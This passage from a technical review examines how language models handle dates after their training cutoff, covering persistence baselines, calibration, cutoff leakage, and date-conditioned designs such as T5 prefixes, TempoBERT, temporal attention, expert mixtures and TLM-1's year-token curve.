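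Changes in word frequency are also correlated within a period. A pandemic changes the frequency of thousands of words at once, so a thousand words from one later year provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about 2025. It could assume one winner of the US presidential election and answer every question accordingly. Half the time it would do extremely well, probably better than a more careful forecaster that weighed both outcomes. They recommend using several separate test periods, each with its own starting date. For a trend model, this means fitting it at several cutoffs and averaging the losses.

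The researcher should also fix the form of the trend before looking at the later text. If the frequency of the word in the example kept doubling, it would pass 100% of all tokens within five years, so every trend model has to level off somewhere. A researcher with enough freedom to choose where can make a trend fit any outcome.

### Plausible documents and accurate documents

The scores described so far apply to real documents, and generated ones need other tests. A generated document is accurate if its claims turn out to be true, and plausible if someone could have written it at the stated date, given how things might have developed.

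Even the best predictor would usually name the wrong Fed chair, so checking the accuracy of a single generated document makes little sense. A better test samples many documents. If a model writes 1,000 articles dated 2028 and 300 of them mention a recession that year, its implied probability of a recession is 30%. With many such probabilities, one can check the model's calibration once the outcomes are known.

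A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster that gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the favorites wins. The second forecaster is much less well calibrated on these questions, because one in five of its 10% predictions came true instead of one in ten, but it is clearly more useful. Log loss on the winner's name ranks them correctly, with 6.6 bits for the first forecaster and 3.3 for the second (lower is better). A test should therefore report both calibration and log loss.

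*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) suggests a related check that covers all words rather than selected events. An accurate model's average uncertainty, or entropy, in the text it generates should be close to its average loss on real text. In the Fed chair example, the best predictor passes because its ten equal probabilities give it both an entropy and a loss of 3.3 bits. The model that gives Powell 90% has an entropy of only 0.8 bits but a loss of 6.6, and nearly all the articles it generated about 2026 would wrongly name Powell as chair. If a model's loss were much higher than its entropy on later text, but not on text from before the cutoff, that would be good evidence that the model is too confident that things will stay the same.

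Plausibility should be assessed by human judges who don't know where each document came from. If they compared generated articles with real ones from the same year, they would mostly be testing accuracy, because judges who lived through 2028 would notice errors such as the wrong Fed chair. A fairer test compares two sets of generated articles. The model writes one set for 2028 and the other for its last training year, and the researcher then changes the dates in the second set to 2028. If judges can't tell the sets apart, asking the model for 2028 has added nothing beyond repeating the recent past.

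Without the second set, high ratings would mean little, because a present-day article with a new date can look convincing. If judges notice a difference, they also have to decide which set looks more like the later year, and people living before that year can only guess. The test would probably work best on years that have already passed, with a model whose training cutoff is earlier than those years and with names and other checkable facts blanked out.

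### When the training cutoff is wrong

All of these tests assume that the model has seen no text from the later period. If it has, it can seem to extrapolate when it is only remembering. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish training cutoff dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. A published date may also cover only the main training data, while the human feedback used in later training is more recent.

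Paleka and colleagues' main example is the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023. Asked when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date as 15 November, although officials had not announced the meeting until 8 November. This suggests leakage, but the answer alone can't rule out a successful prediction. As the researchers acknowledge, in October the press had already discussed a visit, and the model could have guessed the likeliest date.

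Questions about dated events don't settle it either. For the same version of GPT-4o, Pęzik and colleagues found a single drop in accuracy, on 29 October 2023, which agrees well with the official cutoff. But the model declined to answer 99% of the questions after that date, so any later knowledge would have remained hidden. In other cases their results differ from the declared cutoff, in both directions:

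| Model | Declared cutoff | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0125) | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

The GPT-3.5 case is the more serious problem for a test of extrapolation, because the model's training data may include some text from the seven months after its declared cutoff, and a researcher would count correct answers about those months as predictions. Llama 3.1's training data may include little text from its supposed last months, so the test would be harder than it appears and would understate the model's ability.

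A model can answer a few questions about later events correctly without leakage. One model tested by Pęzik and colleagues received full marks on 20 (7.9%) of the 252 questions about events after its training ended. They attribute this to correct guesses and to errors by the language model that graded the answers. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as who won a tennis semi-final. The grader could also accept a statement like "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" when the question asks for the date of his death, which was in March 2025. That answer repeats the recent past, so a lenient grader could give credit for the behavior that the test is supposed to detect.

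A model's real cutoff can also be estimated from perplexity, by finding the date whose text the model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared such estimates with the documented cutoffs of 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. They took the estimates for eight models from Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment and used the same method to estimate the other five.

All 13 estimated cutoffs are too early. The error is six months for the five models trained on the Pile. For the other eight, whose training data runs into 2023, it ranges from three to just over five years and averages about four. The estimate for one version of OLMo-2 is September 2018, but its documented cutoff is December 2023. A researcher who trusted the estimate would treat five years of training text as if it came after the cutoff, and the model would appear to predict that text well.

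The average error is partly due to using the method for a purpose Cheng and colleagues didn't design it for. They wanted to know which version of Wikipedia a model fits best, and over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajama training data comes from versions before 2023. On New York Times articles, which appear once rather than in monthly versions, the perplexity of the models they tested began to rise in early 2020, when the web crawls in the Pile end. The method may therefore work better on news, but they could check this only for models with cutoffs before 2021.

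The release date is the safest limit, since a model can't have trained on text written after its release. Paleka and colleagues call it a strict upper bound, except that a company can later add new facts to the instructions it places before every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the underlying model's cutoff was November 2024. Access to a search engine can also leak later facts. Using the release date leaves only recent months for testing, which may be too short a period to distinguish a trend from persistence.

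### Leaks and false trends in the data

Even when a research team controls the cutoff of its own training data, text from the test period can leak in through the base model. Teams usually start from an existing model and train it further on dated text, as Dhingra and colleagues did with a version of T5 whose web text was newer than their news articles. Models built on the same base share the leak, but it may not help them equally. A time-aware model that receives the label "year: 2020" might recall text about 2020 from the base model's training data, and so beat the persistence baseline without extrapolating. To rule this out, the team has to start the test period after the base model's cutoff or use a point-in-time model.

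Wrong timestamps can bias the result in either direction. Paleka and colleagues note that website owners often update pages without changing the publication date, and that an old article may appear beside recent comments and headlines. If such pages enter the training data under their old dates, they leak later facts. Excluding a website doesn't fully prevent such leaks. The developers of the Falcon-RW model removed all pages from Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in the data that other sites had copied.

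Old text among the test documents has the opposite effect and makes persistence look better than it is. Suppose the share of the word from the earlier example grows to 7%, but a third of the test documents date from the last training year, when it was 4%. The measured share is then 6%, and the trend model's skill score drops from 0.93 to 0.35. Web crawls contain many old pages, so the crawl date is a poor basis for this kind of test.

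A change in the mix of sources can also create a trend in the collection when word use within each source stays the same. Suppose a word always makes up 10% of the tokens on technology sites and 1% everywhere else. If technology sites grow from a third of the collection to two thirds, the word's overall share rises from 4% to 7%. A trend model would again score 0.93, but it would have predicted a change in what the web crawler collected. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each source's share of the collection fixed over time, or by calculating the skill score separately for each source.

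## How is a date given to a language model, and does it help on later years?

The simplest way to give a language model a date is to write it in front of the text, as Dhingra and colleagues did with T5. They wanted to solve two problems they call averaging and forgetting, and they tested the model on news and facts from the two years after its training articles end.

Averaging is the problem in the Fed chair example. Dhingra and colleagues illustrate it with the basketball player LeBron James. Some articles place him at the Cavaliers and others at the Lakers, so a model without dates can end up with low confidence in both. Forgetting happens because the web has grown, so text collections hold more recent documents than old ones. A model may then fail to memorize facts that were true only in a year with few documents.

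### Three versions of T5

All three versions use T5's "large" design, with 737 million parameters per model, and were trained for 300,000 further steps on news from 2010 to 2018. The training data was balanced to include the same number of articles from each year, to counter forgetting. The Uniform model received the articles without dates, while the Temporal model received the same text with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence. The Yearly model is nine models, one for each year, and it answers each question with the model for the matching year. For questions about 2019 and 2020, it uses the 2018 model.

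Separate models avoid averaging, but none of them can learn a pattern that spans several years. Dhingra and colleagues mention the football World Cup, which takes place every four years. A single model that is given the dates could in principle learn that cycle and continue it, which would be trend extrapolation.

They tested the models on two datasets. For the first, they took a million articles a year from CustomNews and blanked out a name or a date in each sentence. They made the second, TempLAMA, from Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. It has 50,310 queries about nine kinds of relation, such as a person's employer, sports team or political party, and includes only queries whose answers have changed over time. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus FC for 2019. They trained the models on a small share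 of these queries to teach them the format, but the test queries concern different people and organizations.

The score is an F1 over the words of each answer, so partly correct answers earn partial credit. For example, answering "Juventus" when the correct answer is "Juventus FC" earns two thirds of a point.

| Model | CustomNews, 2010–18 | CustomNews, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
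|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no dates) | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Yearly (nine models) | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Temporal (date prefix) | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

### Does the date help after 2018?

Giving the model a date raises its score in both periods but only slightly reduces the drop on later years. On CustomNews, Uniform's score drops by 2.8 points on the later years and Temporal's by 2.6. On TempLAMA, they drop by 8.3 and 7.4 points. In 2019–20, Temporal is ahead of Uniform by 1.7 points on CustomNews and 2.4 on TempLAMA, but it was already 1.5 points ahead on both datasets in the years it was trained on.

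The Yearly model is close to a persistence baseline, since it treats every question about 2019 or 2020 as a question about 2018. It scores only 0.4 points below Temporal on TempLAMA and 2.8 points below on CustomNews, where even the Uniform model, which uses no dates, beats it by 1.1 points. Yearly's 2018 model learned from only a ninth of the articles, so this comparison mixes the value of the date with the value of more text. A fairer baseline would be the Temporal model, given the 2019–20 text with the prefix "year: 2018". Without that comparison, we can't tell from these scores whether "year: 2019" adds anything to what the model learned about 2018.

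Dhingra and colleagues examined individual answers, and their findings suggest that the date adds little on later years. They report that none of the models could predict TempLAMA facts that changed after the training period, and that the date only helped the Temporal model carry unchanged facts forward. Many TempLAMA facts last for several years, so repeating the 2018 answer often scores well. Temporal's F1 falls by a quarter between the two periods, roughly the drop expected if a model repeated its 2018 answers and a quarter of them had expired.

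One of their published examples looks like an exception. For Nigel Farage's party in 2019, the Uniform model predicted the UK Independence Party and the Temporal model correctly predicted the Brexit Party. But the Brexit Party launched in early 2019, and T5's original web text runs to April of that year, so the name probably leaked from there. The leak covers only a few of the 24 test months, so it can't account for much of any model's total score. It matters more for the comparison between models, because Temporal leads Uniform by only about two points, and in this example only Temporal, the dated model, produced the leaked answer.

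Perplexity over the blanked-out names and dates gives a similar result. I converted the increases to bits.

| Model | 2010–18 | 2019–20 | Increase in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.68 | 14.37 | 0.30 |
| Yearly | 13.62 | 23.30 | 0.77 |
| Temporal | 11.33 | 13.58 | 0.26 |

Adding the date removes about an eighth of the increase. The Yearly model does much worse on log loss than on F1, probably because F1 scores only a model's top answer, while log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Each yearly model also trained for many more passes over a much smaller set of articles, which tends to make models overconfident.

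If the Temporal model were learning trends, a longer history should help it. Dhingra and colleagues retrained both single models on news from 2004 to 2018. On the 2019–20 news, Temporal's score fell from 29.5 to 28.8 and Uniform's from 27.8 to 27.4. So even with dates, older text didn't help on later years. The test isn't conclusive, because the number of training steps stayed the same and each year received less training.

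Larger T5 models gained more from dates. Averaged over all years from 2010 to 2020, the date prefix lowered a small T5's TempLAMA score by 0.2 points, but raised the 737-million-parameter model's by 1.6 and an 11-billion-parameter model's by 2.1. A larger model can presumably store more separate answers for different years. These averages mostly cover the training years, so we can't tell from them whether a larger model also gains more on later years.

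### Losing confidence at the right speed

A good model's confidence in an answer should fall as the date moves further past its training data, and it should fall faster for facts that change often. For example, Alaska will almost certainly have the same capital in twenty years but a different governor. Dhingra and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

First they took TempLAMA queries that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year in the input to each year from 2019 to 2029. All the models gave the 2018 answer less probability as the year got later. The Temporal model's confidence fell faster for facts with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one, and this difference was larger than in the other models.

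Then they wrote 86 queries about the future, with answers that should change frequently, rarely or never. The site of the NBA All-Star Game changes almost every year, an athlete's home city changes every few years, and the Space Needle stays in Seattle. Every answer was one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so they could calculate the entropy of a model's predictions over a fixed list. A version of T5 that had not been trained on the dated news had low, flat entropy for all three kinds of query. In the Uniform and Temporal models, entropy rose over time and was highest for frequently changing facts and lowest for permanent ones. The Temporal model's entropy for rarely changing and permanent facts stayed roughly constant until 2022 and then began to rise.

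This is the best sign in the study that the Temporal model does more than the persistence baseline. A model that treated 2025 as 2018 would be equally confident about both years. The Temporal model has apparently learned that some kinds of facts change more often than others, and it lowers its confidence accordingly, as the best predictor would for Powell.

There are several reasons for caution. The Uniform model also put the three kinds of facts in the right order, which requires no sense of time if, for example, its training data included many different host cities for the same event. The rise in entropy for permanent facts after 2022 suggests that an unfamiliar year also makes the model less certain in general. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their 86 handwritten queries may be biased and that entropy also depends on how many answers a question allows. Most importantly, they call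 the result better calibration but did not compare the probabilities with what happened. The test shows that the model's uncertainty is in a sensible order, but it leaves open whether the amount of uncertainty is right and whether the model shifts probability to plausible alternatives.

### Cheaper updates

Dates help more clearly once text from the new year exists. Dhingra and colleagues trained their two single models, Uniform and Temporal, further on a mixture of 2019 articles and older ones. At every mixture they tried, the Uniform model improved on 2019 and got worse on 2010–18. The Temporal model got only slightly worse on the older years when new articles made up at most 60% of the mixture. With equal shares of old and new articles, after 10,000 extra steps it performed as well as a Temporal model retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

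The likely reason is that the prefix separates facts by year, so the model can learn that Farage belongs to the Brexit Party in 2019 without weakening its answer for 2014. In a model without dates, the new answer competes with the old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the implied current year of such a model also shifts between two stages of training when the mix of text changes.

### Tokens, vectors and attention

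Dhingra and colleagues gave the date as ordinary text. In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021) instead added a new token to the vocabulary for each period and put the matching token before each sentence. They used BERT, a masked-word model, and called the result TempoBERT. During training they sometimes hid the time token and had the model predict it from the sentence. TempoBERT can therefore predict words from a date or a date from words. The probability it assigns to a date given the words is the weight p(t | context) in the mixture formula.

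Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, left the text alone and changed the model's attention mechanism. Attention computes a new representation of each word as a weighted average over all the words in the text. The weight for a pair of words depends on the product of a "query" vector for one and a "key" vector for the other. A date token in front of the text adds one more item to this average. Temporal attention puts the date inside every weight:

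attention = softmax(Q × (TᵀT ÷ ‖T‖) × Kᵀ ÷ √d) × V.

Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of the words, T holds a learned vector for the date, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Without the middle factor, the formula is ordinary attention.

Both papers tested their models mainly on detecting changes in word meaning. The task is to rank words by how much their meaning differs between two periods, such as 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, and to compare the ranking with human judgments. The correlation on the English data was 0.54 for TempoBERT and 0.62 for temporal attention, and on German it was 0.59 and 0.77. The English test has only 37 words, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 correlation is roughly 0.37 to 0.79. The models had also trained on text from both periods. The results therefore suggest that a date can help a model distinguish periods it has trained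 on, but they don't show that it helps the model predict text from an unseen period.

A third approach treats time as a number. Cao and Wang (2022), in *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation*, multiplied the year, month and day by learned vectors and gave the model the results, which they call a linear prompt. They compared this with a textual prompt, a sentence such as "Today is 18 January 2015."

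These designs differ in how they can represent a year after the training cutoff. TempoBERT and temporal attention learn a separate entry for each period, so a later year has no trained entry. The text "year: 2020" is new too, but it combines familiar digits. A linear prompt represents 2020 as the next point on a line the model already uses, so one might expect it to extrapolate best.

### Outputs that barely respond to the date

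To test this, Cao and Wang collected more than four million revisions of Wikipedia biographies from 2004 to 2021. They gave the model, BART, the box of facts from the side of the page and had it write the opening paragraph. One test set came from the same years as the training data and another from later years, and neither included anyone from the training set. The scores below are BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the real paragraph. Cao and Wang tried adding the date to BART's encoder, which processes the input, and to its decoder, which produces the output.

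| Date given as | Same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 30.81 | 30.48 |
| Sentence, in the encoder | 31.27 | 30.76 |
| Linear prompt, in the encoder | 31.50 | 31.22 |
| Sentence, in the decoder | 31.43 | 31.05 |
| Linear prompt, in the decoder | 30.91 | 30.69 |

Every version with a date does better than the model without one in both periods. Performance also drops less on the later years with linear prompts than with sentences. But all the differences are small, and the box already contains the later facts, so the model doesn't have to predict them.

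Cao and Wang then gave the models false dates for 2,000 examples from each test set. With linear prompts the output hardly changed, and the changes they inspected were unrelated to time. The smaller drop on later years is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation, because an unfamiliar date can't affect the output of a model that ignores dates. Any benefit from the extra vectors came mostly from something other than information about time.

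Writing the date as a sentence did affect the output. One test article from February 2017 reports a loss at News Corp. Given the right date, the model wrote that the loss covered the three months to December. When Cao and Wang changed the date to 9 March, it wrote "the first three months of the year", a period that had not yet ended. The model had learned to connect an article's date with the dates in its summary, but not that companies report a quarter only after it ends. The versions that responded to the date also had larger drops in score on later years than those that ignored it. With the sentence in the encoder, the score fell by 0.51 points, compared with 0.33 with no date.

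### How much can a date save?

A simple bound helps explain why dates do so little for perplexity. Suppose a time-unaware model has learned nine training years perfectly and gives them equal weight. Its probability for a whole document x is then

p(x) = 1/9 × [p(x | 2010) + … + p(x | 2018)].

The sum in brackets is at least as large as its last term, so p(x) is at least a ninth of p(x | 2018). The model's loss on the document is therefore at most log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits higher than that of an equally good model given the year 2018. This bound is on the total loss for the whole document, and it applies to any document, including one from a later year.

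Spread over 551 words, the average article length in the WMT news collection, 3.2 bits is less than 0.006 bits per word. Lazaridou and colleagues' older model did about 0.09 bits per word worse than its control on that collection. If a model treats a later date as its last training year, giving it the date can close only about a fifteenth of such a gap. Real models don't infer dates perfectly, so they may gain somewhat more. But a large gain on long documents from later years would mean either that the dates had helped the model learn its training years better or that it was predicting something no training year contained.

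The date matters more for short texts, which have fewer clues to when they were written. Rosin and colleagues had TempoBERT guess the year of single New York Times sentences from 1981 to 2020, which average 22 tokens. It was right 9.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. A BERT model trained specifically for the task reached only 9.7%. A single sentence therefore contains little information about its year, and an explicit date can add that information, as it did when Dhingra and colleagues had models fill in blanked-out names.

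Information about time helps most with names of people. In work by Agarwal and colleagues on identifying which person, place or organization a name refers to, adding this information raised accuracy for people from 9.63% to 39.91%, while the gains for places and organizations were only 5.15% and 6.49% (cited in Wang, Jatowt and Cai, 2024).

The weakest results come from long passages, as the bound would suggest. In her University of Vienna master's thesis, *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, Dvorkina (2025) fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo on British and Irish texts from 1710 to 1920. She tried four ways of adding a date to the start of each passage, then tested them with true and false dates.

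| Date given as | Perplexity, true date | Perplexity, false date |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 17.52 | – |
| Special token for a 70-year period | 17.53 | 17.63 |
| Sentence naming the period | 17.54 | 17.54 |
| Sentence naming the exact year | 17.54 | 17.54 |
| The year alone | 17.55 | 17.57 |

Fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 19.41 to about 17.5, but the dates didn't lower it further. The model may still have used them, because knowing which of three equally common periods a 1,000-token passage came from could save at most 1.6 bits over the whole passage, which would lower perplexity by only about 0.02.

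The false dates are better evidence of whether the model relies on the date. If it did, it should predict an 1880s novel badly when the novel is labelled as written in the 1720s, but the wrong date raised perplexity by at most 0.1. This may be because the date always matched the text during training. Style and spelling reveal the period after a few sentences, so using the date as well would barely lower the loss.

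Perplexity could still understate a date's influence on generation. When a model writes a document with no other text in its prompt, the date is at first its only clue to the period, and the text it writes in response becomes context for the rest.

### A separate model for each period

Dvorkina had more success with separate models, called experts, for three 70-year periods. The table shows each expert's perplexity on validation text from each period.

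| Text from | Expert for 1710–1780 | Expert for 1780–1850 | Expert for 1850–1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1710–1780 | 17.22 | 18.29 | 18.85 |
| 1780–1850 | 17.26 | 16.37 | 18.13 |
| 1850–1920 | 20.39 | 18.83 | 16.71 |

Each expert is the best of the three on its own period, and using the wrong one raises perplexity by 0.9 to 3.7 points, far more than a false date did. In the bottom row, the experts trained on older text do worse on the latest period. This resembles temporal degradation, but it doesn't test how well a model predicts text from after its training, because OLMo had already trained mainly on modern English before the experts were trained.

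She then combined the experts using a small network that estimates the period of each passage and weights the experts' predictions accordingly. With the best set of experts, test perplexity fell to 16.96, about half a point below the best single model. Information about the period could account for at most 1.6 bits of this reduction, which is roughly 47 bits per 1,000 tokens. Most of the gain presumably comes from the combination having three times as many parameters and averaging several models' predictions. Consistent with this, when the experts had trained without dates, the weighted combination (16.97) did slightly better than sending every text to the expert for its true period (17.00).

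Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained their experts from scratch, which avoids leakage from a base model. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into two-year periods by crawl date, and trained a 480-million-parameter model on each. When a question comes with a year, the system leaves out every expert from a later period and combines the rest:

p(next token) = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(next token),

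where pₖ is the prediction of expert k and the weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1. In the simplest version the weights are equal, and in others a small network chooses them from the text.

The test used 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that change over time, with wrong answers taken mostly from earlier or later years. The best versions of the system scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with around 3 billion parameters, which had the year stated in their prompts. The system also chose answers from after the question's date up to 15% less often. That reduction is built into the design, because the system leaves out the experts trained on later text.

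Splitting the data among experts lowered the average score on eight general benchmarks, from 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text to 49.6% for the best combinations of experts. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens.

None of the questions go beyond 2024, so Faro and colleagues provide no evidence about later years. But the formula limits what the system could do there. For a question about 2028, every expert would be active, and a weighted average can never exceed the largest value in it. If three successive experts gave a word probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4% in some context, the combined probability could not exceed 4%, whatever the weights, so the system could not continue the trend to 8%.

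## What does a model do with a date outside its training range?

Faro and colleagues designed their system to combine all its experts when given a date after its training range. Most time-aware models have no such rule. Training lowers their loss on documents from the training years and never scores their predictions for other dates. If the training data ends in 2018, two models could make the same predictions for every year up to then, while one treats 2025 like 2018 and the other produces gibberish for 2025. Both would have the same training loss, so training would not favor either. What a model does with 2025 therefore depends on how it represents dates and what else it has learned, such as that 2025 comes after 2018.

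### Four possible behaviors

A model could repeat its last training year, carry trends forward, ignore the date, or write text that mentions the date but is otherwise unaffected by it. Researchers can test which it does by changing the date in the input and measuring how the model's probabilities change. Suppose again that a word makes up 1% of all tokens in 2016, 2% in 2017 and 4% in 2018, the last year of training. The table shows the word's expected share under each behavior, using invented numbers for the trend.

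| Behavior | Given 2016 | Given 2018 | Given 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last year | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Carries the trend forward | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Ignores the date | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Only mentions the date | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3%, but "2020" appears in the text |

If the share is the same for 2018 and 2020, the model could be repeating 2018 or ignoring dates. Testing an earlier year distinguishes the two. A higher share for 2020 is not enough to show that the model is following a trend, because an unfamiliar date might raise the probability of many kinds of words. The model should also lower the share of words that were becoming rarer, and its predictions should beat the persistence baseline on real text from 2020.

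A researcher can check whether a model does more than mention the date by generating documents for two different years and removing the dates, along with anything calculated from them, such as ages and anniversaries. If the two sets then look the same, the date has changed nothing else. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested behaved close to this way, since a year in the prompt rarely changed their verb tenses.

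A date in the prompt can also change what the text is about instead of when it seems to have been written. In the training data of a model with a 2018 cutoff, "2028" appears mostly in articles about plans and projections, such as Los Angeles preparing to host the 2028 Olympics. If asked for an article dated December 2028, the model might produce one that reads as if it were written in 2018, with the Games still ten years away, even though they would be over by that date.

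One model can show several of these behaviors at once. Dhingra and colleagues' date-prefixed T5 repeated 2018 answers for 2019 and 2020, but its confidence fell for later years, and fell further for facts that had changed often. The test therefore has to cover different kinds of words separately.

### What a later year looks like to the model

A year written as text, as in Dhingra and colleagues' prefix, at least consists of digits that appear in the training data. The full number, such as "2028", probably appears there too, but only in documents written before that year.

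A model with a separate token for each year, such as TempoBERT, has no token for a year outside its training range. A programmer could add one for 2028, but its vector would hold whatever starting value the programmer chose. The rest of the network has never trained with that vector, so the output could resemble text from any training year or none.

Some designs link the years mathematically. Rosin and Radinsky describe an earlier version of BERT, by Hofmann and colleagues, that connects the vectors of neighboring periods through a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how a quantity varies over time. It can estimate the quantity for a date with no data, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The estimate depends on the kind of change the researcher assumes. If the researcher assumes that the vector follows a random walk, in which every step is independent of the ones before, the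 best estimate for any later year is the vector for the last year with data. This is the same prediction as the persistence baseline, with uncertainty that grows over time.

For a date outside its training range, an ensemble of yearly models has to use the model for the nearest year, as Dhingra and colleagues' ensemble did. Their year-specific models lost accuracy faster on years after their training year than on years before it, so this substitution works less well for dates after that range than for dates before it.

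### TLM-1

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) examines what a model learns about its year tokens. Its Temporal Language Model 1 (TLM-1) is a masked-word model like BERT, trained on 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. The text comes from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which was designed for tracking changes in the language. Each document starts with one of 30 year tokens, which marks the year it comes from.

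During training the model has to fill in hidden words and, in some documents, a hidden year. In outline, the loss on a document is

loss = −log₂ p(hidden words | visible text) − log₂ p(year | visible text),

where the visible text includes the year token unless it is hidden, and the second term counts only when it is. Like TempoBERT, TLM-1 therefore learns both to predict words and to date documents. It fills in the right year about 70% of the time, while random guessing would be right 3% of the time. TempoBERT's much lower accuracy is not comparable, because it had to date single sentences.

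The obvious way to ask TLM-1 about a year is to give it that year's token and have it fill a gap in a sentence. However, Duderstadt and Helm started from an existing model that had already trained on more recent text, so it might put a recent name in a sentence from 1995. They get around this with Bayes' rule, which turns the question into one about dating:

p(word | sentence, year) = p(year | sentence with the word) × p(word | sentence) ÷ p(year | sentence).

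For the sentence "President ___ made a speech today" and the year 2012, the model fills the blank with each candidate name in turn, hides the year token, and gives the probability that the year is 2012. The formula multiplies that probability by the name's starting probability, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

| Name | Starting probability | Probability of 2012, given the name | Product | Result for 2012 |
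|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 6.25% |
| Bush | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Obama | 25% | 12% | 3% | 75% |
| Trump | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The equal starting probabilities stop the base model from favoring a recent president. In their study of changes in word meaning, Duderstadt and Helm likewise gave equal weight to the model's ten most probable words for each gap.

In that study, the method worked within the training years. For the word "cell", the likely substitutes form two groups, centered on the early 1990s and the late 2010s. Duderstadt and Helm scored how clearly such groups separate for 50 words that had gained a new meaning, such as "tweet" and "cloud", and for the number words from "one" to "twenty", whose meanings should be stable. The 95% confidence interval for the median score was 0.18 to 0.23 for the changed words and 0.01 to 0.03 for the numbers.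 They chose the 50 words themselves from dictionaries, so the benchmark mostly contains clear cases.

The query can't be used for 2028 as it stands. It requires the probability that a sentence dates from 2028, but TLM-1 divides all its probability among the 30 years in its training range, 1990 to 2019. It has to assign an article from 2024 to one of those years.

### The year tokens form a curve

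Each year token is a vector, and Duderstadt and Helm gave all 30 the same starting value. The loss doesn't encode the order of the years, because the model dates a document by choosing among 30 unrelated labels. After training, however, the vectors lie along a curve in the order of the years.

They measured this with Isomap, which uses the distances between neighboring points to place a set of points along a single line. They then compared the order on the line with the real order using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.98, which means that about four of the 435 pairs formed by the thirty years were in the wrong order.

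Duderstadt and Helm call this the "temporal control curve" and see it as evidence that the model learns how language changes. They conjecture, but do not test, that one could extend the curve past 2019 and give the model the vectors for later years to estimate how likely a piece of future language is.

The order of the tokens is weak evidence for the conjecture, because it could arise just from neighboring years having similar text. The news of 2004 resembles that of 2005 more than that of 2015, so training should push the vectors for 2004 and 2005 in similar directions. A random walk in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also appear ordered. The distance between two of its points grows steadily with the number of steps between them, so Isomap would put the points in almost perfect order, even though the direction of the next step is unpredictable. A high tau therefore shows that the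 model has learned which years are close together, but not that the past steps help predict the next one.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, estimated the dates of texts from their embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. They subtracted the embeddings of some early texts from those of some late texts to get a direction, then used the position of any other text along that direction to estimate its date. On news from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged vector for each day, this method ordered the days between the early and late examples well, but positions for later days did not continue along the line. Neither did positions for earlier days when the direction came from later text.

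They argue that the direction reflects the news of that period, not time in general. For example, a direction that separates 2020 from 2021 might mostly track the course of the pandemic, which would be little help in telling 2024 from 2025. The result makes the conjecture about TLM-1 less likely, because Feuerstein and colleagues' vectors were also in good temporal order. It doesn't refute the conjecture, since they used straight lines instead of a curve and dated existing texts instead of predicting new ones.

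### A test of the conjecture

There appears to be no published test of the conjecture so far. One could run it on past years, without waiting for new text:

1. Train a model like TLM-1 on text from 1990 to 2009, starting from scratch or from a base model with no later text.
2. Fit a curve to its 20 year tokens, with the type of curve chosen in advance, and extend it to get a vector for each year from 2010 to 2019.
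3. Measure the model's loss on text from those years with the extended vectors, and again with the 2009 token.
4. For comparison, keep the rest of the model fixed and train a token for each later year on separate text from that year.

The skill score can be computed directly from the results, with the 2009 token as the persistence baseline and the trained tokens as the measure of how much any vector could help. The conjecture requires a score clearly above 0 at several cutoffs. A useful control would be to test random vectors as far from the 2009 token as the extended ones. If these do equally well, any gain comes from moving away from 2009 in general rather than from following the direction of the curve.

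A version that takes less compute would use the existing TLM-1, fit the curve to the tokens for 1990 to 2014, and check whether the curve predicts the token for 2015. This would test whether the steps along the curve are regular, but not whether the model can predict later text, because the rest of the network has already trained on text from 2015 to 2019.

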